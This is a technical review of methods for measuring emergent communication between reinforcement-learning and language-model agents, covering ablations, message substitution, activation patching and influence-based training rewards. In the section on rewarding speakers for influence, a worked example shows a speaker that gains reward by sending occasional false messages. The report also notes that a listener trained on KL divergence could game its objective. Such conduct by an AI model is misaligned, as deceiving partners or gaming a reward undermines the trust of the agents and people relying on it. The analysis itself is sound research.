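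The choice of replacement value is still unsettled. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses zeros in its main experiments, but it calls zero an arbitrary value to the model and repeats the experiments with averages.

### Influence that leaves reward unchanged

Suppose there are two landmarks and the pair earns 1 for reaching either. The speaker picks A or B at random, and the listener goes left after A and right after B. The message fully determines where the listener goes, so CIC is 0.693 nats. Neither ablation test detects this, because a listener without messages also reaches a landmark and earns 1.

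Blanking a trained pair's channel and training a new pair without one can also give different results. Suppose that two agents earn a reward of 1 if they meet at the same door. The speaker chooses the left or right door at random and announces it, and the listener goes there. If a researcher blanks the channel, the listener no longer knows which door the speaker chose, and they meet half the time. But a new pair trained without a channel can settle on "always left" and meet every time. Average reward falls by 0.5 in the first test and does not fall in the second.

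Lowe and colleagues say that communication need not raise reward, because agents may do equally well by learning a convention, as their own agents did when the payoffs never changed.

Helpful and harmful messages can cancel out as well. Suppose the speaker's interests match the listener's in half of games and conflict in the other half, and the listener cannot tell which kind of game it is in. The speaker names the correct landmark when their interests match and the wrong one when they conflict. If the listener follows the symbol 90 percent of the time, it succeeds in 90 percent of the games where interests match and 10 percent of the games where they conflict. Its overall success rate is 50 percent, the same as guessing.

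The table compares the four cases, with a reward of 1 for each success. It uses the history-based version of CIC, which lets messages vary with anything the listener does not know.

| Case | CIC (nats) | Loss from blanking | Loss from retraining without a channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listener that needs only the sum of the message | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Two equally good landmarks | 0.693 | 0 | 0 |
| Announced door | 0.693 | 0.5 | 0 |
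| Helpful and harmful messages | 0.368 | 0 | 0 |

Retraining without the channel gives zero in all four cases, and blanking the channel gives the same loss for a listener that ignores the speaker as for one that always obeys it.

When Sun and colleagues removed messages between six agents, the reward fell by only 0.41. They conclude that messages between neighbors carry little value for decisions in a ring of that size. They may be right about value, but the figure does not show how often a message changed an agent's move. Their paper also shows how averaging can hide effects. A symbol may make going left better in one situation and worse in another, so its average effect is zero even though it matters in both. When the researchers designed their code using such averages, the agents lost 8.18 of the 9.82 in reward that communication had added.

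Reward is also a poor way to rank training methods, since better movement can raise it too. Suppose one method's agents earn 10 with a channel and 8 without, while another's earn 14 and 13. The second method earns more, but communication adds only half as much. To check for such an effect, Sun and colleagues held the teacher fixed, a network that guides the agents' training and has access to all their information. In the two-agent task, agents with the teacher but no messages scored −19.27. The score rose to −14.49 with messages that the agents learned to construct themselves, and to −9.59 with the researchers' own method of choosing symbols. The best competing method scored −14.98, so the teacher alone does not explain their method's lead over it.

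### What a gain from training with a channel shows

Lowe and colleagues recommend always measuring the gain in reward from adding a channel. They call this gain a strong indicator of communication and regard it as sufficient to establish both signaling and listening. They object to removing the channel at test time, and instead recommend training each algorithm from scratch with and without one.

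In some tasks this is conclusive, as with the flag hidden in one of two corridors, where a silent listener could only guess which one to search. The argument depends on knowing the best reward that any silent pair could earn, which we can call $J^*$. The gain from a channel then splits into two parts:

$$\Delta_{\text{retrain}} = \big[J(\pi_S, \pi_L) - J^*\big] + \big[J^* - J(\pi'_S, \pi'_L)\big].$$

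The first part is positive only if the channel gives the agents a benefit that no silent strategy could match. The second part is the gap between the reward the silent agents earned and the most they could have earned. It is never negative, and training can make it large for reasons unrelated to what the messages contain.

In *Communicating Plans, Not Percepts* (Hill, Koh and Jishnuanandh, 2025), two agents in a 10×10 grid have to occupy two different goals within 200 steps, and each can see only two cells away. Agents that exchanged one-bit messages succeeded in 30.8 percent of episodes, compared with 0.0 percent for agents trained without communication. Hill, Koh and Jishnuanandh take this as evidence that the task requires communication.

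That can't be right if the agents know their own coordinates, as they do in the paper's description of the task. Both could follow the same closed route through all 100 cells and stop at the first goal that the other is not already occupying. They would succeed every time, in at most 99 steps, without sending any messages. The score of 0.0 percent reflects a failure to learn, so the whole gain here comes from its second part.

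Training was just as fragile when Hill and colleagues gave agents longer messages or larger vocabularies, and most of these versions failed to reach even 1 percent success. Comparing them with a working silent pair would have made communication look harmful. Agents also failed to learn a variant in which each could see only its teammate's goal, so they had to exchange information to succeed.

A channel can also help agents learn without carrying useful messages. Lazaridou and Baroni note that the extra network capacity may help training even if the agents never communicate. *Towards Language-Augmented Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) provides evidence of a related effect in agents that learned to describe what they saw in language but exchanged no messages. They performed better than agents without the language training. If a researcher had added language training and a channel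 together, part of the gain would have looked like a benefit of communication.

Sun and colleagues' second system shows how hard it is to remove only the channel. In a game where three agents must catch prey together, success rose from 53.2 percent without messages to 96.0 percent with them. Both versions had the same main network, training budget and initial settings, but the silent one also lacked a reference branch, a part of the network used only in training, which shows what an agent would do if it could read the sender's full internal state. In a different task, the channel added 2.87 to the reward, and leaving out the training loss for the reference branch lowered the reward by 0.69. That training loss may have helped by improving the messages, so part of the 0.69 could be a benefit of communication. The silent agents in the prey game also fell to between 10 and 14 percent success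 during training and then recovered slowly, so longer training might have narrowed the gap.

A better baseline keeps the channel but scrambles its messages throughout training. The agents then have the same networks, inputs, outputs and number of weights to train, but no information passes between them. Lowe and colleagues did this in their matrix games and found almost no difference in reward. Scrambled symbols may hold agents back by adding noise, so it is worth also training a third group with no channel. If that group matches the scrambled one, neither the noise nor the extra capacity made much difference.

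Scrambling messages would not rule out every alternative explanation if agents also receive their own messages. *Self-Regulation through Communication in Evolved Neural Agents* (2026) describes simulated agents that respond to a predator and can hear their own calls. With full communication, all of them had a perfect fitness score of 1.0. When the researchers stopped agents from hearing themselves, one group still scored 0.90, but another fell to 0.40 because its agents were using their own calls to control what they did next. Removing the whole channel would also have stopped agents from using their own calls, and the resulting drop in fitness would have looked like evidence that they were listening to each other.

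Wu and Xiao (2026), in *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI*, use a control suited to this problem. Their agents receive an echo of the symbol they have just sent. The control replaces this echo with a symbol that the same agent sent in a different episode, which has the same statistics as a real echo but no connection with the current episode.

Silent agents may also find other ways to communicate. Lazaridou and Baroni describe a study in which agents without a verbal channel coordinated by pointing, guiding and pushing each other. If these methods work nearly as well as symbols, agents retrained without the channel will earn nearly as much reward, even if the original agents relied heavily on symbols.

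### Recent ablation tests and their controls

Hill and colleagues also ran a blanking test. In a 6×6 grid where agents could see everything, they replaced every message from trained agents with 0. Success fell from 89.4 to 88.6 percent, and they concluded that the agents were actively using the messages. When agents had a limited view, success fell from 31.89 to 30.26 percent.

Because 0 is one of the two real messages, it is a more familiar input than a blank, although an unbroken run of zeros may still be unusual. The larger problem is that the drop is only 0.8 percentage points. A difference that small would need about 12,000 test episodes in each condition to reach twice its standard error, and the paper gives no margin of error. The researchers also compared agents' actions after each message. One agent moved up 13.5 percent of the time after 0 and 4.5 percent after 1. Over all five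 actions, the mutual information is only about 0.017 nats if the two messages were equally common, so the relationship is weaker than those percentages suggest. The figure also pools different situations, so a common cause could have produced it. Feeding each agent both messages in the same situation would have tested directly whether the message changes the action, and would have required one extra run of the network per step.

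Removing only some messages can understate how much agents depend on them. In Sun and colleagues' two-agent task, randomly dropping 30 percent of messages lowered the score only from −9.78 to −9.88, although communication as a whole improved it by 9.82. The sender probably repeats much the same information from one step to the next, so losing one message has little effect. Hooker and colleagues similarly found that deleting some pixels has little effect while others still carry the same information.

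Other studies replace messages with real ones from the wrong source. *Decentralized Master-Mind* (2026) tests agents that find paths through mazes by telling their neighbors where they intend to go. The researchers shuffled the messages among the trained agents without changing the agents themselves, and success fell sharply in large teams. Shuffling would not have affected a listener like the one in the first example, so this drop is much better evidence of listening than a drop after blanking. But the test combines what Li and Janson call deletion and spoofing, so the drop may overstate the value of communication. A shuffled message can report the plan of an agent elsewhere in the maze, and acting on it may be worse than having no message.

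*Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents* (2026) studies agents that exchange lists of numbers from inside their networks. It replaces a message with zeros, with random numbers that have the same average and spread as real messages, with the receiver's own message, or with a message from another test question. On one set of questions, the substitute must come from a question with a different answer. The receiver's prompt and private information stay the same throughout, which helps separate the effect of a message's content from the effect of receiving any message.

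## Replacing messages in language-model agents

The one-step CIC calculation requires feeding the listener every possible message. This is impossible when messages between language models can be a paragraph long, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (words or fragments of words) allows $10^{500}$ different messages of 100 tokens. Some systems use latent communication, in which the speaker sends numbers from inside its network instead of text. These messages are continuous, so they can't be listed at all.

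Blanking the channel doesn't avoid the problem, because an empty message is also unusual input for a language model. In *When Does Latent Communication Pay?*, Cheng, Das and Ramnath (2026) tested systems whose messages are key-value caches, the numbers a model stores for later use about each token it has read. When they replaced the cache with zeros, the accuracy of one model, Mistral-Nemo-12B, on the GSM8K benchmark of school math problems fell from 79 percent to about 1 percent. When they instead used the cache from a different problem, its accuracy was 80 percent. The drop therefore came from the zeros disabling the model, not from the loss of the right message.

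### A real message from another case

The remedy is to have the speaker write a message for every question in a batch, then shuffle the messages so that no question keeps its own. Each message occurs as often as before. Cheng and colleagues point out that malformed input therefore cannot explain a difference in accuracy between matched and mismatched messages.

Pairing a question with a message about something else may still be unusual, but Cheng and colleagues' results suggest that it did no harm in at least one task. The listener's accuracy stayed at 100 percent with a mismatched cache when its prompt also contained the facts it needed.

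The same method works for text. In *The Cost of Consensus*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) gave debating agents reasoning that their peers had written about unrelated problems. They warn that this reasoning may still help, because it can contain useful arithmetic steps or show the expected answer format. Comparing matched and mismatched messages excludes these benefits and measures only the effect of content specific to the question.

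Substitution also changes what is measured. In many benchmarks, both models see the same question. In the relay that Cheng and colleagues studied, the speaker also computes its cache without randomness. The question then determines the message, so the original CIC would be zero, as it was for the truthful speaker. Drawing substitutes from other questions is closer to using the pooled weights of Janzing and colleagues, which let the message vary.

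### Four messages and five measures

*Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?* applies this method to LatentMAS, a system in which copies of one language model work in sequence and each copy passes its cache to the next. The experiments use Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B. The benchmarks are GSM8K, ARC-Challenge (ARC-C), which contains multiple-choice science questions, and MATH-500, which contains competition math problems.

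The listener answers each question under four conditions. It receives no message, the actual message, a message of similar length that the speaker produced for another question in the same benchmark, or a message that the listener produced itself with the same amount of computation. The researchers use four different substitutes from other questions and average the results. Five measures come from these conditions:

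| Measure | What it compares | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Positive signaling (PS) | The message and whether the speaker's own answer was correct | Mutual information |
| Positive listening (PL) | The actual message and no message | Divergence between predictions |
| CIC | The actual message and another question's message | Divergence between predictions |
| Content-attributable gain (CAG) | The actual message and another question's message | Difference in accuracy |
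| Self-substitution gap (SSG) | The actual message and the listener's own message | Difference in accuracy |

The CIC in this table is not the mutual information that Lowe and colleagues defined. It is a Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares two distributions, $P$ and $Q$, with their average $R = (P+Q)/2$:

$$D_{JS}(P,Q) = \tfrac{1}{2} D_{KL}(P \,\Vert\, R) + \tfrac{1}{2} D_{KL}(Q \,\Vert\, R).$$

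Here $P$ gives the listener's probabilities for the next token after the actual message, and $Q$ gives them after the substitute. The divergence is zero if the two distributions are identical and can't exceed $\ln 2$, or 0.693 nats. Unlike KL divergence, it doesn't depend on the order of the distributions. It also doesn't account for how often the speaker sends each message.

The 90 percent listener's responses to A and B diverge by 0.368 nats, the same as its CIC when the symbols are equally common. But half of all randomly chosen substitutes would then be the same symbol as the original, which lowers the average divergence to 0.184 nats. Language-model benchmarks can have a similar problem. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, the substitute came from a question with the same correct answer in only 1.4 percent of GSM8K cases, but in 26.4 percent of ARC-C cases, where questions usually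 have four options.

### Splitting an accuracy difference in two

Let $U_0$ be the listener's accuracy without a message, $U_{\text{cur}}$ its accuracy with the actual message, and $U_{\text{oth}}$ its accuracy with another question's message. The overall effect of communication then splits exactly into two parts:

$$U_{\text{cur}} - U_0 = \big(U_{\text{oth}} - U_0\big) + \big(U_{\text{cur}} - U_{\text{oth}}\big).$$

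The first part is the effect of receiving a message about the wrong question. The second is CAG, the difference that the right content makes. In percentage points, the results were:

| Benchmark | Model | Questions | Runs per question | Overall effect | Other question's message | CAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 4B | 100 | 3 | −1.00 | −6.17 | +5.17 |
| GSM8K | 8B | 60 | 2 | +1.67 | +3.96 | −2.29 |
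| ARC-C | 4B | 80 | 2 | −0.63 | −2.97 | +2.34 |
| ARC-C | 8B | 40 | 2 | 0.00 | −1.56 | +1.56 |
| MATH-500 | 4B | 60 | 1 | +15.00 | +8.33 | +6.67 |
| MATH-500 | 8B | 40 | 1 | +10.00 | +8.13 | +1.88 |

On GSM8K, the 4B model responded to its messages, although the actual message reduced its correct answers by a net of only three in 300 runs. Another question's message lowered accuracy by 6.17 points, and the right content recovered 5.17 of those points. The 95 percent confidence intervals for both effects exclude zero. Because the two effects nearly cancel, a researcher who saw only the net result might conclude that the listener ignored its messages.

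This does not prove that the right content helped, because the wrong content may have done harm, as with the shuffled messages in the maze task. CAG includes both that harm and any benefit from the right content.

The samples are also small. For the 8B model on GSM8K, the overall effect is two answers in 120 runs, so both signs may have reversed by chance. The ARC-C intervals include zero. On MATH-500, messages raised accuracy by 10 points or more with both models, but most of that gain remained when the message came from another problem. The interval for CAG there runs from 0.42 to 12.50 points with the 4B model and includes zero with the 8B model.

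Comparing the speaker's messages with the listener's own gives mixed results. For the 4B model on GSM8K, SSG was −2.00 points, with an interval that includes zero, so the speaker's message was no better than one the listener could write for itself. For the 8B model on MATH-500, SSG was +10.00, with an interval from 2.50 to 20.00. But CAG was only 1.88, so the listener did about 8 points worse with its own message about the right problem than with the speaker's message about a wrong one. With 40 questions and one run each, this is more likely to be noise or an effect of the message's form than evidence that a separate speaker helps.

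### A larger test of the same system

Cheng and colleagues audited the same relay with 500 questions per benchmark and five runs per question. They also tested the listener without a message, so their results can be split the same way. The two effects of a message in this table are calculated from their average accuracies. MedQA contains medical exam questions.

| Benchmark | Model | Overall effect | Other question's message | CAG |
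|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 4B | −1.60 | −3.12 | +1.52 |
| GSM8K | 8B | +0.64 | +0.64 | 0.00 |
| ARC-C | 4B | −7.36 | −7.56 | +0.20 |
| ARC-C | 8B | −0.04 | +0.32 | −0.36 |
| MedQA | 8B | +11.00 | +10.60 | +0.40 |

In the larger audit, the 4B model shows the same pattern on GSM8K, but the effect is smaller. The 95 percent interval for its CAG was 0.32 to 2.72 points when the researchers resampled both questions and runs. The 8B model's negative CAG does not reappear. The two audits used different questions, but the larger one provides much stronger evidence that the right content added little on GSM8K.

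Cheng and colleagues' results also support a stronger conclusion than a failure to find an effect. The LatentMAS paper reported an average gain of 2.8 percent over agents that exchange text. Cheng and colleagues used 2.8 points as their margin and showed statistically that CAG lay within it in all seven of their tests with Qwen3 models. They could not show this for Mistral-Nemo-12B.

On MedQA, the listener gained 11 points from a message, and it gained almost as much when the message was about another patient. The answer format explains part of this. Without a message, the scoring program couldn't read 554 of the listener's 2,500 answers and counted them as wrong, compared with 34 when the listener received the actual message. Among readable answers, the listener was right about 82 percent of the time alone and 76 percent of the time with the message. The questions that produced unreadable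 answers may have been harder, so this doesn't show that messages did harm, but it suggests that much of their benefit didn't come from their medical content.

The listener could have solved all these problems alone. Cheng and colleagues also tested a task it couldn't solve alone. They gave the speaker four invented pairs of names and code words, then showed the listener only a code word and had it pick the matching name. Qwen3-8B answered every question correctly with the actual message, but only 23 to 25 percent correctly when the speaker had seen irrelevant pairs. If the four answers are equally common, this listener has a history-based CIC of $\ln 4$, or 1.386 nats.

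When the listener received a message from another question, its accuracy fell to 11 percent, well below chance, because it followed the wrong message. About 64 percent of its answers matched the name that message supported. The mismatched message gives a CAG of 89 points, 13 more than the comparison with irrelevant pairs, because it misleads the listener as well as depriving it of the information it needs.

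Although the same task required the information in the message, a system called C2C, which converts one model's cache for use by a different model, did no better with the right message than with a mismatched one. KVComm, which transmits only some layers of the cache, scored 31 to 33 percent with the right message and 22 to 23 percent with a mismatched one.

### Why sensitivity did not predict accuracy

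*Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?* also compares PL and CIC at the first token of the listener's output with the listener's final accuracy. In several runs of the 4B model, both the presence and the identity of a message strongly affected the first token. Large effects on GSM8K or ARC-C did not imply a gain in accuracy, and messages improved accuracy on MATH-500 even in runs where they barely affected the first token.

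A divergence measures how far the probabilities move, but not whether they move toward the right answer. Its size can also be a poor guide to whether the answer changes. Suppose a listener always gives whichever of two answers it assigns the higher probability. If a message lowers the probability of the correct answer from 0.95 to 0.60, the Jensen–Shannon divergence is 0.097 nats, but the answer stays the same. If a message raises that probability from 0.49 to 0.51, the divergence is only 0.0002 nats, but the answer changes from wrong to right.

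Measuring divergence at the first token can also miss effects that appear later in the output. The models in this study could write up to 2,048 tokens, and a small change near the start can change the reasoning that follows. The researchers also measured divergence along a fixed continuation, which covers more of the output. But the listener can't depart from the fixed text, so this measure can miss the same delayed effects.

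### Swapping facts between diffusion models

A diffusion language model starts with masked text and revises all of it repeatedly, instead of writing from left to right. In *Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents*, one such model sends another a summary of its internal state, as four lists of 128 numbers, before either has finished its answer.

In the simplest task, answering requires a chain of two to four facts, which the researchers divided between the speaker and the listener. A small model, Tiny-A2D, got 8.6 percent of answers right without a message, 72.9 percent with the matching message and 9.3 percent with a message from another example. Replacing the message with zeros, random numbers or the listener's own messages also left accuracy near chance. Since the mismatched message gave almost none of the benefit, extra computation or a generally helpful prompt can't explain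 the gain.

The test examples come in pairs that give the listener identical information but differ in one of the speaker's facts, and therefore in the correct answer. When the researchers swapped this fact, the listener changed its answer in 89.4 percent of cases and gave the new correct answer in 72.9 percent. In the 16.5 percent where the answer changed but not to the correct one, the message influenced the listener without conveying the right fact. CIC would count these cases as influence too.

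The second figure equals the accuracy with matching messages, probably because swapping the speaker's fact turns one example into its partner, so the swap repeats the accuracy test on the same examples. The new information is how often the answer changed.

A larger model, Dream-7B, was given a task that required a request and a reply. The listener was told which of ten slots to look up, and its partner was given the table of codes but not the slot. Accuracy was 9.8 percent without messages, 100 percent with them and zero with mismatched ones. A single exchange just before the answer raised accuracy only to 10.8 percent, because the partner had not yet received the request when it wrote its message. Intervening only on the final reply would miss the request's influence on the partner.

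The most revealing results are on QASC, a set of science questions with eight options. Each question depends on two facts, and each agent received one of them. Dream-7B's accuracy was 72.6 percent without messages, 80.8 percent with matching messages and 46.8 percent with messages from questions that had different answers. The gap of 34.0 points between matching and mismatched messages therefore combines a gain of 8.2 points from the matching ones and a loss of 25.8 points from the mismatched ones. The gap is good evidence that the agents listened, but it is about four times the benefit they got from communicating.

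These results come from channels trained for each task. For Tiny-A2D, the training explicitly made messages differ when the speaker held different facts. The experiment therefore shows that diffusion models can use such a channel, but not that they would develop one by themselves.

### Tracing a text message inside the listener

Replacing a message shows that it matters, but not how it changes the listener's answer. *Social Circuits behind Multi-agent Echo Chambers* looks for the change in the listener's activations, the numbers its network computes as it reads. The method uses three runs:

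1. The listener reads the original message, and the researchers record its activations and the log probability it gives to each candidate answer.
2. It reads the same input with the message removed or its tokens shuffled.
3. It repeats the second run, but the researchers replace selected activations with those recorded in the first.

The difference between the first two runs is the effect of the message. If the third run reproduces this effect, the replaced activations are enough to produce it without the message.

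The researchers compared runs with and without a candidate message on questions that require facts from several Wikipedia passages. When the message had changed the listener's choice between two answers, replacing activations restored that choice 97.81 percent of the time in Gemma-3-4B and 96.73 percent in Qwen3-4B. Activation changes from a different message about the same question did so only 41.07 percent of the time in Gemma and 55.06 percent in Qwen, which suggests that the changes are largely specific to a message.

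The very high recovery is less surprising given that the researchers replaced activations in six layers at the last token before the answer, where the network has already gathered most of the information it needs to choose. In a second task, in which several agents share misleading evidence, they replaced activations after the message but not at the tokens immediately before the answer. Recovery was only 16.39 percent in Gemma-3-4B, 1.33 percent in Qwen3-4B and 4.88 percent in Qwen3-8B. The tasks differ in other ways too, but the choice of location probably explains much of the difference in recovery.

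Average effects can also hide failures in individual cases, as an example in the paper's appendix shows. Before the listener reads a message, its score for one answer minus its score for the other is −2 on each of two questions. The message raises this difference to −1 on the first question and 1 on the second, while replacing activations raises it to 1 and −1. The average increase is 2 either way, so recovery appears perfect, but on both questions the listener gives the opposite answer to the one it gives after reading the message.

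The researchers also edited the messages to find out which part had the effect. In the task with misleading evidence, Gemma-3-4B's accuracy was 89.65 percent with the original message and 90.14 percent with only its facts and reasoning, but 52.22 percent with only the suggested answer. The listener therefore did more than copy the speaker's conclusion. But facts and reasoning that supported a wrong answer also led it to change correct answers to wrong ones.

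In *Who Convinced Whom?*, Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) examined when a message takes effect by making agents answer before writing any reasoning. Agents may change their answers simply because they get a second chance, so the researchers compared debate with agents reconsidering alone. Among Qwen3.5-9B agents that eventually changed their answer, the immediate answer already matched the final one in 65.4 percent of cases when they had read other agents' messages, and in 22.3 percent when they had reconsidered alone. In debate, many of the changes therefore came before the agent wrote any justification.

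They then inserted other text in place of the listener's own reasoning. A repeated filler sentence barely changed the result, but real reasoning about a different question cut the gap between the two conditions from 43.0 to 4.6 points.

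## Rewarding influence and listening in training

So far, this report has treated CIC as a way to examine agents that learned from task reward alone. Researchers can also reward influence during training, either by rewarding a speaker for having it or a listener for responding to it. Jaques and colleagues introduced their version of the measure for this purpose. But once agents are trained on the measure, a high score may show only that the training worked.

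### Rewarding the speaker

In the communication experiment that Jaques and colleagues ran, each agent's network has one output for actions and another for symbols. Only reward from the environment trains the action output. The symbol output learns from a weighted sum,

$$r = \alpha e + \beta c,$$

where $e$ is the environmental reward and $c$ is the influence reward. If the speaker has just sent $m$, the influence reward adds up its effects on all listeners $j$:

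$$c = \sum_j D_{KL}\Big(\pi_j(a \mid x_j, m) \,\Big\Vert\, \sum_{m'} p(m' \mid x_j)\, \pi_j(a \mid x_j, m')\Big).$$

Here $x_j$ is the listener's current view and memory, and $m'$ runs over the messages the speaker could have sent. The second distribution is the message-free policy, so the expected reward for each listener is the mutual information between message and action. The researchers used the divergence for the message actually sent because its value differs from symbol to symbol, which should make it easier to learn which symbols have an effect. Other divergences worked about as well.

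They tested the reward in two games in which five agents collect apples. In Cleanup, apples grow only if some agents stop collecting to clean a river. In Harvest, apples grow back more slowly when few are left nearby, so picking too many destroys the supply. The table gives the group's total reward at the end of training. Inequity aversion is an earlier method that penalizes unequal rewards and requires agents to see what the others earn.

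| Training | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| Environmental reward only, no channel | 89 | 485 |
| Inequity aversion | 275 | 750 |
| Reward for influence through actions | 190 | 1073 |
| Reward for influence through messages | 166 | 951 |
| Influence through actions, estimated with a learned model | 392 | 588 |

Agents that had the same channel but learned their symbols from environmental reward are a fairer baseline for the messages. The influence-trained agents learned faster than they did and earned more reward for most of training in both games. In Cleanup, the best setting had $\alpha = 0$, so those speakers learned what to send from influence alone.

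These results are from the best settings found in a random search, with five seeds each. In Harvest, the researchers also discarded runs in which one agent never learned to pick apples, because having one fewer competitor raised the group's total. Agents trained for influence still scored higher when the researchers weighted the total by how equally the agents shared it.

### Learning a model of the other agents

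Computing the influence reward directly requires access to the listener's policy, which independent agents would not have. Jaques and colleagues instead give each agent a model of the other agents, made of extra network layers that learn to predict everyone's next action from their previous actions and the agent's own view. The agent uses the model to predict how others would respond to different actions it could have taken, then computes its own influence reward by comparing the predictions. The researchers tested this with influence through actions, but the same method could work for messages.

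The model learns from recorded play, so a common cause such as the lamp could distort its predictions. Jaques and colleagues avoid this by holding fixed what the influencing agent saw, since that determines its action. But if an agent always turns left in some situation, its model still has no data on how others react when it turns right, and the reward depends on a guess. The predictions are also worse for agents out of sight, so the researchers rewarded only influence over agents in view. They acknowledge that this may encourage agents to stay close together.

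### Must an influential message be useful?

An agent can influence another by getting in its way, and *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) points out that the influence reward ignores whether influence benefits anyone. Jaques and colleagues accept this for actions but argue that messages are different, because a listener can ignore a message and its action policy learns only from environmental reward. The listener should therefore change its behavior only when the message helps it earn more reward.

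They offer two pieces of evidence. The first is that an agent's influence exceeded its own average in less than 10 percent of time steps, which they interpret as listeners paying attention only when it benefits them. But a rare symbol would produce the same pattern. In the earlier example, the speaker sends "warning" 10 percent of the time and the listener attends to every message, yet influence is above average only for the warnings.

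The other evidence is that agents that were influenced more also earned more. Across 100 combinations of settings and seeds, the correlation was 0.67 in Cleanup and 0.34 in Harvest, so influence accounts for about 45 percent of the variation in individual reward in Cleanup and 12 percent in Harvest. Since the settings varied too, poor ones may have produced agents that neither listened nor collected many apples. Replacing the messages to trained agents and measuring their reward would test more directly whether listening raises reward.

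Jaques and colleagues note that their agents meet repeatedly, so a speaker that lies should lose its influence, but that this may not hold in one-shot interactions.

Even repeated interaction does not remove the incentive to lie. Suppose only the speaker can see the target, which is on the left in 80 percent of games. The listener goes left after message A and right after message B. The speaker's only reward is the influence reward.

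| Speaker | Share of B | Influence (nats) | Listener's success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always truthful | 20% | 0.500 | 100% |
| Falsely sends B in 15% of all games | 35% | 0.647 | 85% |
| Flips a coin | 50% | 0.693 | 50% |

A listener that ignored the speaker and always went left would succeed 80 percent of the time, so it would learn to ignore the coin flipper, as Jaques and colleagues expect. But it does better by obeying the occasional liar than by ignoring it, so the liar keeps its influence and earns more reward than the truthful speaker. The liar can keep adding false Bs until they are almost as common as true ones, and by then the listener gains almost nothing from the channel.

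The argument therefore supports a weaker conclusion than the one Jaques and colleagues draw. A listener that has learned well should not, on average, do worse by following messages, but one that is still learning can. More influence also does not necessarily mean more benefit.

### Rewarding the listener

Eccles and colleagues add two losses to the agents' training objectives, one for signaling and one for listening. They note that most policies that do well on these losses earn little reward. The losses are meant only to get agents to start using the channel, after which ordinary reward can shape what they say.

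The signaling loss favors speakers that use all their symbols but choose among them according to what they have observed. In the form that Villanger and Bojesen give, it is

$$L_{\text{signal}} = -H(\bar{p}) + \lambda \big(H(p(\cdot \mid x)) - H_{\text{target}}\big)^2,$$

where $\bar{p}$ is how often the speaker sends each symbol overall, $p(\cdot \mid x)$ is its message policy after history $x$, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms. Maximizing the mutual information between histories and messages would push the second entropy to zero. Eccles and colleagues found that this led to poor solutions. A speaker that is certain to send A after some history can't gradually switch to B without passing through a point where it is at least as uncertain as a coin flip, and the loss would penalize it on the way. They therefore aim for a moderate entropy, typically about half the maximum.

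The listening loss uses the learned message-free policy $\hat{\pi}$:

$$L_{\text{listen}}(x_t) = -\sum_a \big| \pi(a \mid x_t) - \hat{\pi}(a \mid x'_t) \big|.$$

The sum is the L1 distance between the two distributions. For the 90 percent listener it is 0.8 after either symbol, and it cannot exceed 2. Eccles and colleagues measure CIC with the KL divergence but train with the L1 distance because they found that it made training more stable. A likely reason is that the KL divergence has no upper limit. If $\hat{\pi}$ gives an action a probability of 0.01, a listener that takes it with certainty scores 4.6 nats. If that probability falls to 0.001, the score rises to 6.9, while the L1 distance barely changes. A listener trained on the KL divergence could therefore gain a lot by taking the action with the lowest probability under $\hat{\pi}$.

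The loss covers all earlier messages. A version based on one-step CIC, which covers only the latest message, brought no improvement over the baseline.

### What the losses achieved

Eccles and colleagues tested the losses on the digit task and Treasure Hunt, with 50 pairs in each condition. They counted a run in the digit task as good if its final average reward was above 0.2, which is twice what a pair can earn without communicating. In Treasure Hunt the threshold was 13, the most that any of 50 pairs without a channel had earned.

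| Added to training | Good runs, digit task | Good runs, Treasure Hunt | Average reward, Treasure Hunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 28% | 12.45 |
| Listening loss | 88% | 64% | 13.94 |
| Signaling loss | 98% | 84% | 14.22 |
| Both losses | 100% | 94% | 15.14 |

Rewarding the speaker for influence, as Jaques and colleagues did, produced no good runs in the digit task and no significant gain in Treasure Hunt.

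To see why the losses worked, the researchers tracked how much each agent could gain from the channel during training in the digit task. The listener's potential gain is the difference in reward between the best possible response to the current speaker and the best policy without messages. The speaker's is the difference in reward between the best possible messages for the current listener and random ones. Without either loss, both gains stayed low. With the listening loss, the speaker's potential gain rose first and the listener's followed, while the signaling loss reversed that order. Each loss therefore gave the other agent a reason to start using the channel.

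At the start, the listener ignores all symbols, so the influence reward is zero for each of them and the speaker has nothing to learn from. Eccles and colleagues report that their speakers seemed unable to gain any influence. They also identify a deeper problem, that for a given listener, the most influential way of choosing messages has no connection with what the speaker sees. If the listener goes left after A and right after B, and each side is equally likely to hold the target, a speaker that chooses between A and B by flipping a coin earns 0.693 nats, the same as one that signals the target's side.

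This does not explain why the same reward helped in Cleanup and Harvest. In those games, the symbol and action outputs share most of their network, so symbols could reflect the speaker's situation as a by-product, as they did in Lowe and colleagues' matrix games. A listener would then have something to learn from. But agents in Treasure Hunt also share layers this way, so the shared layers can't be the whole explanation.

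The losses do not guarantee a good protocol either. In the median Treasure Hunt pair trained with both, the speaker reported on only one tunnel and left its partner to search the rest. Villanger and Bojesen trained speakers on the signaling loss, on reward, or on both, in a game where one agent guesses a three-letter sequence from the other's messages. With discrete symbols, speakers scored 0.551 out of 1 with the signaling loss alone, 0.693 with reward alone, and 0.782 with both. Villanger and Bojesen suggest that reward helps the speaker choose what to say when a message can't hold everything.

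### Rewarding influence only when it helps

Newer methods try to combine influence with benefit. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MAGIC*, start from the observation that an agent can greatly change a teammate's route and lower the team's reward by doing so. Their method measures the effects of actions, not messages. It replaces one agent's action with alternatives, uses a learned model of the environment to simulate the next three steps, and measures how far the teammates' simulated futures diverge. The agent's extra reward is

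$$r_{\text{influence}} = \lambda\, \kappa\, c,$$

where $c$ is the size of the effect and $\lambda$ a fixed weight. The gate $\kappa$ lies between 0 and 1, and is higher when the team's latest step turned out better than expected in terms of task reward.

The table shows results for Predator Prey, in which agents chase a target, and average win rates on three StarCraft combat maps.

| Training | Predator Prey reward | StarCraft wins |
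|---|---|---|
| No influence reward | 34.1 | 75.6% |
| Jaques and colleagues' reward | 42.9 | not tested |
| Effects over three steps, no gate | 47.3 | 84.4% |
| Effects over three steps, with gate | 57.6 | 88.8% |

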